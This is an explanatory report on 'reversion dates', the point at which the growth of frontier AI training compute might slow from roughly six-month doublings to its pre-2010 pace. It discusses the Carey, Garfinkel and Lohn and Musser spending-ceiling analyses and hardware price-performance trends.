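# Reversion dates: when the fast growth of AI training compute may slow to Moore's-law rates

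## What a reversion date is

A reversion date is the date from which the computation used to train the largest AI models grows at a pace closer to its rate in the decades before 2010 than to its rate since. That computation doubled roughly every twenty months before about 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla defined the term in March 2022, in a projection for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware. They were estimating how much computation future models might use, which depends heavily on how long the fast growth lasts. Over ten years, doubling every six months multiplies the starting amount by about a million, while doubling every twenty months multiplies it by 64.

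### Counting the computation

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers based on data, mostly through additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure the amount of computation, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS, which chip makers use to rate their products, means operations per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in a model's final training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) excludes the trial runs in which developers choose settings, because papers often do not report them.

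Developers seldom publish the total either, so researchers estimate it. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez described two methods in *AI and Compute* (2018), an analysis for OpenAI. The first multiplies the number of operations the model's design requires for each training example by the number of examples. The second multiplies the number of chips, their rated speed, the training time and a guess at the fraction of that speed the chips achieved. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Assuming the cards ran at a third of their rated speed, the second method gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the first gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The two estimates are not always this close, and Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

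They also explained that they counted computation per model, rather than chip speed or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months. Neither figure measures training compute, since a company can use its chips for customers or experiments instead of one large training run.

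These quantities vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six orders of magnitude more than AlexNet. A constant growth rate can be given as a doubling time, a yearly factor, or a number of orders of magnitude per year. If the doubling time is d months, the yearly factor is 2 raised to the power 12/d, and the base-10 logarithm of that factor is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. A quantity that doubles every six months therefore grows 4x a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, while one that doubles every twenty months grows only 1.5x a year, or 0.18 orders of magnitude.

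### How fast the trend has been

Amodei and Hernandez used data on about 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. They found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012.

The idea of a reversion date rests on figures from Sevilla and colleagues, who studied 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They put the change of pace at around 2010. They also thought they saw a separate series of large-scale models beginning in late 2015, when big companies started to use 10 to 100 times more computation than expected from the trend. Computation in that series grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

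*Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (Epoch AI, 2024) used three times as many estimates and gave the range in its title as the best summary of recent growth. The current figure, from the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

| Source | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
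|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | about 15 systems, 2012–2018 | about 12x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 systems, 1952–2010 | 1.5x | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale systems, late 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
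| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest at each date, 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest at each date, after 2018 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

Where a source gives only one of the two rates, the other follows from the conversion above.

Much of the spread comes from which models are in the sample and when the sample ends. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's answer. OpenAI's sample ended just after a few very large systems had been trained with far more compute than the rest. This could be a single trend that slowed after 2017, or two trends that the earlier analysis mixed together. Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends, but they picked out the large-scale models by eye before setting the statistical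 threshold, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice the rate of the field, because they had started small and were catching up. Among the ten largest language models, growth dropped to about 5x a year once they reached the overall frontier around mid-2020. The growth rate of a fast-growing subset can therefore be a poor guide to growth at the frontier, and small models could keep growing for years after the largest had stopped.

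The relevant series for a reversion date is the training compute of frontier models, because the case for an eventual slowdown rests largely on cost, which first constrains whoever trains the largest model.

### Three meanings of Moore's law

The slow rate is usually called the rate of Moore's law, and the name causes trouble because people use it for three different things.

In its narrowest sense, Moore's law, named after the engineer Gordon Moore, is that the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubles roughly every two years. This version describes manufacturing and does not cover prices.

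A looser sense of Moore's law concerns price-performance, the computation one gets per dollar of hardware. This can grow at a different rate from transistor density, for instance when denser chips also cost more. Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. That is close to twenty months, so the two figures are easy to confuse. The growth was uneven, however. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

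Sevilla and colleagues measured a doubling time of 21.3 months for training compute before 2010, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29, and noted that this roughly matches Moore's law. One would expect this match if researchers' budgets hardly grew and better chips accounted for nearly all the growth. OpenAI's addendum more cautiously attributed the slow growth to some mixture of technical limits on how much computation a system could use and limits on what people would spend.

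From here on, "Moore's-law rate" means only the rate at which training compute grew before 2010, and a reversion is a return to that rate. "Fast trend" means the six-month doubling of training compute in the deep-learning era. A new chip that beats or misses the two-year transistor schedule does not show whether a reversion has happened, though it may bear on when one will.

### From a definition to a test

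Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla define a reversion date as the date from which training compute grows more like Moore's law than like the six-month doubling of recent years. They call the result a projection of past trends, not their best guess about the future. The definition doesn't specify how to measure similarity, but their simulation does. In the simulation, growth at any moment is a weighted geometric mean of the two trends, with all the weight on the fast trend in 2022 and less each year after that. They describe the reversion date as the point when the weight on the fast trend reaches one half.

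With equal weights, the geometric mean of a six-month and a twenty-month doubling time is the square root of 6 × 20, or 10.95 months. The dividing line is therefore a doubling time of about 11 months. That is growth of 2.1x a year or, in a form that is easier to check against data, almost tenfold every three years. The three authors do not print this number; it is calculated from their definition.

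The line of 2.1x a year comes from the geometric mean of the two doubling times, which gives the same answer whether one starts from doubling times or from growth rates. Other averages would move it. The arithmetic mean of the doubling times is 13 months, while averaging the orders of magnitude gained per year gives 9.2 months. The formula that Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla print also departs slightly from their own description. It puts the weight on the faster trend at 0.61 at the reversion date, which implies a doubling time of 9.6 months. The weight falls to one half only about 18% further out, so a nominal date of 2034 would really be 2036. None of this moves the line very far. A measured rate between about 1.9x and 2.5x a year is a borderline case, and which side of 2.1x it falls on should not be given much weight.

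### Hard cases

A one-year pause in frontier growth does not count as a reversion if the old pace then resumes. A single year is a poor guide, because Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be accurate only within a factor of about two, and a year at 4x differs from a year at 2.1x by slightly less than that. The difference is much easier to see over three years, when compute grows by a factor of 64 on the fast trend, 10 at the dividing line and 3.5 at the Moore's-law rate. One flat year between two years at 4x still gives a factor of 16, which is above the dividing line. Two flat years and one at 4x would give a factor of 4, which is below it.

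A fall from 5x to 3x a year does not count as a reversion either. At 3x a year, compute doubles every 7.6 months, which is still closer in ratio to six months than to twenty. Epoch AI found strong evidence that a similar slowdown happened around 2018, when growth among the ten largest models fell to 4.2x a year, or to 3.3x counting two of DeepMind's Go programs. Neither rate is close to a reversion. A smaller slowdown can still matter a great deal, because ten years at 3x yield about 165 times less compute than ten years at 5x.

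If the largest training runs stop growing, their growth rate is infinitely far from both reference rates on a ratio scale, so it makes more sense to treat the 11-month figure as a threshold. A three-year plateau then counts as a reversion, even though growth has fallen below the rate it was supposed to revert to. A collapse, in which companies train smaller models than before, also counts. On a chart of record-setting runs, a collapse looks the same as a plateau because a record cannot go down, so they can be distinguished only by the average size of new frontier models.

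The most awkward case is a long lull that ends, and this has already happened once. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. He concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. This lull would have met the three-year test for a reversion. In March 2023, however, OpenAI released GPT-4, which according to Epoch AI took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 68 times as much as GPT-3 less than three years earlier.

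Part of the lull came from a single estimate of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues report Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. In their own series of record-setting models, adding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master raised the recent doubling time to about a year, longer than the 11-month threshold. But Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times lower. Most of the compute used to train such programs generated data by playing simulated games, so the two figures may measure different things.

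The lull still appears in the revised numbers. In the same table, Google's translation system GNMT set the record in September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and three years later the record had risen only to 2.2 × 10²². Six weeks after that, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, raised it fivefold to 1.1 × 10²³. From GNMT to GPT-3, however, the record doubled about every eight months, which is well within the range of fast growth.

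The test should therefore use a group of the largest models, such as the ten largest at each date, because one outlier or bad estimate can distort a series of single records for years. Any finding of reversion should also stay provisional. If training compute later returns to the fast trend line, as it did after 2020, the slow period was a lull. Otherwise, the reversion date is the start of the slow period, so nobody can know the date until some years after it has passed.

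### Growth after a reversion

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla warn that training compute may well take longer than twenty months to double after the reversion date, although the word "reversion" suggests a return to that rate. Once budgets can grow no faster than the economy, nearly all further growth has to come from cheaper computation. They think Moore's law will likely break down in some important way over the next few decades, in which case they would expect a doubling time substantially longer than twenty months.

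In an invented but not extreme example, if spending on the largest run grew 3% a year and price-performance doubled only every four years, training compute would grow about 1.22x a year and double every 41 months, about half the speed of the Moore's-law rate. The simulation does not allow for such a slowdown. Its slow rate combines the measured pre-2010 growth with a standard twenty-month doubling, so its figures for the years well after a reversion are probably too high if chip progress weakens. The 11-month line would not change, because both of the rates that determine it are past rates.

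## The argument that spending must stop the trend

The main reason to expect a reversion is that fast growth gets more expensive every year. Chips become cheaper, but far too slowly to pay for a doubling of training compute every six months, so developers have to cover the difference with bigger budgets. The argument has four steps:

1. Training compute grows faster than price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys.
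2. The cost of the largest training run therefore grows exponentially.
3. There is a spending ceiling, the most that any actor could or would spend on one run.
4. The trend therefore ends, at the latest, when the cost of the largest run reaches the ceiling.

### From the premises to a number of years

Suppose the largest run costs C dollars today and the ceiling is S dollars. Let g be the yearly growth of training compute and p the yearly growth of price-performance, both in orders of magnitude. Each year the largest run needs 10^g times as many operations, and each operation costs 10^p times less, so the cost of the run multiplies by 10^(g − p). After t years it is C × 10^((g − p)t). Setting this equal to S and taking logarithms gives the time left:

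t = log₁₀(S / C) / (g − p)

The numerator is the number of tenfold cost increases that remain before the ceiling, and the denominator is the number that happen each year. If a run costs $100 million and the ceiling is $10 billion, two tenfold increases remain. If compute doubles every six months (0.60 orders of magnitude a year) and price-performance doubles every two years (0.15), cost grows by 0.45 orders of magnitude a year and reaches the ceiling in 4.4 years.

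Raising the ceiling in this example from $10 billion to $100 billion adds only 2.2 years, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the ceiling. The growth rate matters more. If compute doubled every 3.5 months instead of every six, the run would reach the original ceiling in 2.3 years. Two forecasters who disagree tenfold about the ceiling can therefore predict closer dates than two who disagree about the doubling time.

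The formula treats the ceiling as fixed. If the ceiling rises by s orders of magnitude a year, s must also be subtracted from the denominator. Ordinary economic growth makes almost no difference, since 3% a year is only 0.013 orders of magnitude. But if the ceiling rises as fast as the cost, the cost never reaches it.

### Carey's estimate

Ryan Carey made this calculation in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), a guest post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He wrote it less than two months after OpenAI published its analysis, and he used a doubling time of 3.5 months.

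Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, which he estimated cost about $10 million, though the evidence for that number was thin. DeepMind's chief executive had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the chips at Google's public rate would also have cost $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that. That guess put the final run at around $3 million and the whole experiment, including trial runs, at $3–10 million.

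He used a range for price-performance, from a tenfold improvement every 4 years (the long-run record) to one every 12 years (the more recent record). He supposed that a government might spend at most $200 billion (1% of US GDP, roughly the Manhattan Project's share) and a company at most $20 billion (about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google). He concluded that a government could keep up with the trend for 5–6 years and a company for 3.5–4.5. New hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement, would add 3–4 years, for a maximum of about 10 years.

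Carey's third footnote appears to contain a small mistake. When compute doubles every 3.5 months, it grows tenfold in 0.969 years, which is a rate of 1.032 orders of magnitude a year. To find how fast cost grows, one subtracts the growth rate of price-performance from that rate, but Carey subtracted it from 0.969, the number of years. With the correction, cost grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, instead of every 1.13 to 1.39, and the government's limit comes after about 4.5–5.5 years.

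| Ceiling | Years left, Carey's method | Years left, corrected | Corrected, compute doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (company) | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 | 6.4–9.4 |
| $200 billion (government) | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 | 8.3–12.2 |
| $200 billion, with chips 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 | 14.1–20.7 |

The last two columns are recalculations from Carey's inputs. The correction changes the dates by months, far less than the choice of doubling time, which changes them by years. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a government starting in mid-2018 reaches its ceiling in 2023 or at the very start of 2024. With a doubling time of six months, it reaches the ceiling between late 2026 and late 2030.

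Carey said his figures were upper bounds. The trend could halt sooner, suddenly or gradually, for example if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than people expected. He thought it could last much beyond a decade only if economic output started growing about tenfold a year. He called this a really extreme scenario that would presumably require huge economic gains from very powerful AI.

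### The case for continuation

OpenAI agreed in 2018 that cost would eventually limit growth, but did not think the limit was close. The largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Most neural-network computation went into running finished models, so companies could train bigger models by redirecting chips they already had, or could afford to buy many more. Startups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers could combine several new methods for spreading training over more chips. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was there, and warned against being confident that it would stop soon.

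OpenAI also pointed out that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". But at the pace it had measured, the hardware for a single run would have grown from $5 million to the full $1 trillion in only 5 to 6.5 years, assuming price trends between no improvement and Carey's faster rate.

Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief technology officer at the time, gave a more definite forecast at a congressional hearing on 26 June 2018. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he said that OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for five years "using only today's proven hardware technologies". He compared the growth so far to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasted 800 years, and said that after five more years it would last 100 million years. That further increase of about 125,000 times roughly matches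 five years of doubling every 3.5 months.

His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is milder. It also predicts that the trend will continue, and mentions more than 45 hardware startups that OpenAI was tracking. But for the next five years it predicts only "substantial increases in compute each year", which would also be true if growth were much slower.

Carey quoted the spoken version in his notes and called it a bold prediction. By his figures, companies would have dropped out before the five years were over, and a government could have continued for at most one year beyond that. Brockman's evidence concerned whether engineers could build and use the machines, whereas Carey asked who would pay for them. With Carey's starting cost and price trends, a run 125,000 times larger than AlphaGo Zero would have cost between $70 billion and $480 billion in 2023, even with proven hardware.

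### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Much of the interest in the trend came from what it might imply about when very capable AI would arrive, so Carey also asked how much compute training runs would reach before the money ran out. He measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Simulating a human brain for eighteen years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days at the median of the estimates he used, which ranged from 200 to 7 × 10¹³. On the fast trend, the largest run would pass the median within 3.5 years. An AI trained with that much compute might learn as well as a person, if its algorithms were as efficient and it had similar data and built-in knowledge.

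In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts that he revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel argued that the same data could just as easily count against rapid progress. If people who had already seen how much AI had improved then learned that the improvement had taken far more computation than they thought, they should conclude that each increase in computation had produced less progress than they thought. They should also conclude that the growth in computation was less sustainable, for the reasons Carey gave. If computation was a main driver of progress, then progress would slow fairly soon, with the field still disappointingly far from its goal.

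Garfinkel considered this something like the default interpretation, because people read similar trends in other fields this way. Drug companies worry about "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards), the observation that drug development has not sped up despite exponential growth in research spending. Economists have made similar points about agriculture and chip manufacturing. Anyone who interprets the AI trend differently should be able to explain why.

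Garfinkel allowed that such an explanation might exist. Suppose there is a threshold, such as the computation needed to match a human brain, beyond which developers could quickly train systems to do much of what people do. Faster growth would then bring that point closer, perhaps to five years away instead of ten. This argument requires estimating the threshold, showing that compute will reach it before growth stops, and showing that reaching it is nearly enough to build such systems. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, so the data matter less if progress depends on the compute a typical good researcher can use.

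His first inference is sound if people had judged AI's progress correctly before they saw the data. If their impressions of progress were vague, they could instead conclude that systems had improved more than they had realised. By the same reasoning, if compute was growing more slowly than OpenAI's figure suggested, each increase produced more progress, and the growth could last longer.

The argument is about AI progress rather than compute, but it matters for a reversion date because expected progress affects the ceiling on spending. A company that expects little benefit from a training run ten times larger may refuse to pay for it long before it runs out of money.

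### Lohn and Musser's projection

The most detailed version of the spending argument came three and a half years after Carey's. Lohn and Musser (2022) presented it in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that has the same main title as OpenAI's analysis. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend and estimated the cost of training at each point. They used Google's cloud rates for its own AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips always ran at full speed. Real chips never do, so this assumption kept the cost estimates low and the predicted dates late.

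At these prices, GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million, though they thought the true cost was probably closer to $4.6 million. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, while the trend line was at 20,000 on the day OpenAI released it. By the end of 2021 the line had reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would cost more than $450 million. They then worked out when the cost of staying on the trend would pass that of some famously expensive projects.

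| Cost of one training run | Date on the 3.4-month line, at constant prices |
|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| Entire US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper computation hardly changed the result. If computation per dollar doubled every four years, the line would cross US GDP in November 2026, five months later. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. The effect is small because a 3.4-month doubling adds 1.06 orders of magnitude to compute each year, and doubling computation per dollar every two years offsets only 0.15.

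Lohn and Musser also checked the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, which they considered an overestimate. Even so, by December 2025 a model on the trend line would have needed all of these chips for three years. An error of a factor of ten in the supply estimate would move that date by only one year. They added that coordinating so many processors might be the hardest problem.

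They concluded that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken. They expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly. They also concluded that progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computation, and they advised policymakers to prioritize talent over outspending rivals on computing power.

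That conclusion goes beyond the cost calculation, because the same brief shows that compute could still grow a great deal after falling below the trend line. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model with a hundred times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days to train, over a hundred times GPT-3's compute. They put its cost at about $200 million, less than a tenth of what the National Ignition Facility cost. A still larger model would cost just over $2 billion by their estimate, which they thought a government could easily afford.

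### What happened to the trend

The 3.5-month trend ended far sooner than the spending ceilings required. The record barely moved between 2018 and 2021, according to the Lyzhov estimates in the previous section. The five years in Brockman's prediction ended in mid-2023. By then GPT-4 had used about 130 times as much compute as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, roughly a thousandth of the growth he had predicted.

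Developers had stopped multiplying their spending even though they could still afford to multiply it many times over. The $4.6 million that Lohn and Musser thought likely for GPT-3 is not much more than the $3 million Carey estimated for AlphaGo Zero's final run, and it is less than 1/4,000 of his ceiling for a company. Carey's ceilings measured how much an actor could spend, but the limit in those years was apparently how much anyone wanted to spend or knew how to spend usefully.

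Part of the explanation is probably that the early growth started from almost nothing. OpenAI said the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most leading results used no more than eight chips. A laboratory can go from eight chips to several hundred without anyone outside the project noticing the cost, but it can't keep repeating that increase so easily. Sevilla and colleagues also attribute both OpenAI's very fast rate and Lyzhov's near-standstill partly to small samples.

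After the lull, growth resumed. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The record therefore grew about 3,100-fold in 93 months, doubling about every eight months. The doubling time does not depend much on Grok 4, since it is about nine months if the period ends instead with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra of December 2023, for which Epoch AI gives a low-precision estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

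It does depend on where one starts:

| Starting point | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling time from there to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 5.1 months |
| GNMT, September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 6.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 8.0 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.8 months |

Starting from AlphaGo Zero gives the slowest growth because OpenAI's estimate of its compute, which is far above Epoch AI's, puts it well ahead of its time. Carey and Brockman both extended the steepest stretch of the record from its highest point, so they were likely to overshoot even if money had been unlimited.

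### Upper bounds read as forecasts

The spending argument held up well as an upper bound. If compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in July 2025 would have taken about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that run would have cost around $16 trillion. No one could have paid that, so Carey was right that the trend had to end sooner, as were Lohn and Musser.

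An upper bound is only the latest date the trend could end, though, and it may end sooner. Read as a forecast, Carey's 3.5–4.5 years would have meant that companies would keep up the pace until about 2022, but they had already fallen behind by then.

A limit on how long one growth rate can last also doesn't apply to slower rates. When growth slows, the largest run takes longer to reach any given size, so computation has more time to become cheaper. In Carey's projection, a company hits its $20 billion ceiling with a run of 13 million petaflop/s-days. Grok 4 took about 5.8 million, almost half as many, and Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, about a fortieth of that ceiling. This estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on vague public statements by xAI. But it is close to the $360 million that Carey's starting cost and faster price trend give over the almost eight years the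 growth actually took.

Lohn and Musser's dates change in the same way if the projection starts from GPT-3's likely cost of $4.6 million instead of the trend line, and compute doubles every six months. With computation per dollar still doubling every four years, as they assumed, the largest run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson around the end of 2026 instead of in 2023, and as much as a year of Apollo in late 2029 instead of in 2024. Their argument allowed for years of growth at the six-month pace, and the compute used in the largest training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Their advice to rely less on compute did not follow from the end of the 3.4-month trend.

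Spending ceilings can also rise. According to Quartz (2026), Brockman has testified that OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure covers all of the company's computing, not just one training run, but it is two and a half times the $20 billion ceiling that Carey based on the largest research budgets of his day. That ceiling was reasonable given companies' accounts in 2018, but using it today would mean assuming that OpenAI could spend at most 40% of its expected 2026 computing budget on its largest model.

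## Cheaper chips and specialised accelerators

Cheaper chips only modestly postpone the date at which the largest training run reaches a spending ceiling, because training compute grows much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI puts current growth at 5x a year for training compute and 1.49x for price-performance, so a developer has to spend about 3.4 times as much each year to stay on the trend, compared with five times as much if chips never improved. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year, which is close to this figure.

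When Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla redid Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling, they used three rates of price decline. In the "bearish" scenario of this 2022 projection for Epoch AI, the cost of computation falls tenfold every 12 years. It takes 7 years in the middle scenario and 4 in the "bullish" one. The fast trend lasts about 8, 12 and 18 years respectively, but the middle total includes 3 extra years for specialised hardware and the bullish total includes 6. Without those extra years, the totals match a run that starts at $10 million and grows to $200 billion, which were Carey's starting cost and government ceiling. Holding both amounts fixed shows what the rate does by itself:

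| Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Yearly growth in price-performance | Years until the run costs $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1x | 7.1 |
| 12 years | 1.21x | 8.3 |
| 7 years | 1.39x | 9.4 |
| 4 years | 1.78x | 12.2 |

Going from 12 years to 7 delays the ceiling by 1.1 years, and going from 7 to 4 delays it by another 2.9. The delay grows disproportionately because it depends on the gap between the growth rates of compute and price-performance, which narrows as chips improve faster. If chip prices froze, the ceiling would arrive only 1.1 years sooner than in the bearish case.

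### Evidence for the three rates

Carey took both ends of his range from AI Impacts. For the slow end, AI Impacts compared the launch prices and theoretical speeds of graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally built to draw images but also suit neural networks. Up to late 2017, the cost of 32-bit arithmetic on these chips was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Old price lists from Passmark, a benchmarking site, implied a tenfold fall every 12 years. The two datasets agree despite using different measures of performance, which is fairly good evidence for the slow rate in that period.

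The faster estimates have weaker support. AI Impacts reported that the cost of computing fell tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, but every eight years over 75 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* also discusses a Wikipedia price list that shows a tenfold fall about every four years. Many of the list's entries had no good evidence behind them, and its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any that AI Impacts could find. Coyle and Hampton (2023), whose data included cloud computing and new types of chips, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

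A larger study by Epoch AI covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar improved tenfold every 8.2 years. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used in notable machine-learning work, it took 6.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 10.4. Epoch AI trusted the slower rate more, because the faster one might simply reflect laboratories buying better GPUs over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated 7 years for AI chips, and Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) gave a rate equivalent to a tenfold improvement every 8.8 years.

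The current figure of 1.49x a year comes from a different method. Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation, so chips that sell in large numbers count for more. At 1.49x a year, costs fall tenfold in 5.8 years (90% interval: 4.5 to 7.5). This is somewhat faster than the seven years in the middle scenario, which is still within the interval.

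The series covers only twelve quarters, from 2023 to 2025, and most of the growth came from a single generational change, to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A window ending a year earlier would have given a much lower rate. A longer comparison gives the same rate as the full series, which is somewhat reassuring. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 1.49x a year over nine years.

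*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found a slightly slower rate for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007, 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Source | Hardware | Arithmetic | Years per tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | GPUs to 2017 | 32-bit | 10–16 |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 6.9 |
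| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips | 32-bit | 7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI | 24 types of AI chip, sold 2023–2025 | any, adjusted for number of bits | 5.8 |

If the price of compute falls tenfold every 5.8 years, the cost of the training run in the first table reaches $200 billion after 10.0 years. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for that rate give 9.2 and 11.3 years, so even a fairly large error in the rate moves the date by only about a year.

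### What makes a chip specialised

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in each tick of the chip's clock. The tensor cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 each did 64 of these steps per tick, enough to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that tensor cores, together with the hardware support for 16-bit numbers added a year earlier, raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

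Storing each number in fewer bits also helps. The circuits for narrow numbers take up less of the chip, and the chip has less data to move. Epoch AI found that AI chips run, on average, about 5x as fast in a 19-bit format as they do in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 8x as fast at 16 bits, 13x at 8 bits and 18x at 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, gained more, about 15x at 16 bits and 30x at 8 bits. These gains already include the effect of tensor cores, so one can't multiply them by the tenfold gain above.

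*Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post by Merritt, describes a thousandfold improvement over a decade in how fast a single GPU runs a finished model (inference). In his 2023 Hot Chips slides, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally attributes about 16x to number formats, 12.5x to more complex instructions such as those of tensor cores, and only 2.5x to better manufacturing. Those multiply to 500, and the remaining factor of two is what Nvidia's chips can gain by skipping multiplications by zero.

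This is a vendor's account of peak speed per chip, and it leaves out price. It also overstates the gains for training, because developers often train at higher precision than they need for inference to keep the model accurate. But if the breakdown is roughly right, transistor improvements accounted for very little of the decade's progress, and most of it came from design changes that a chip maker can't repeat indefinitely.

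Faster memory and faster links between chips bring a chip closer to its rated speed by reducing the time it spends waiting for data. Training typically achieves only 20–70% of the rated speed. In 2016 Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks close to the processor, and the highest memory bandwidth among its data-centre chips rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. The H100's proprietary link to other chips carries 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard connection.

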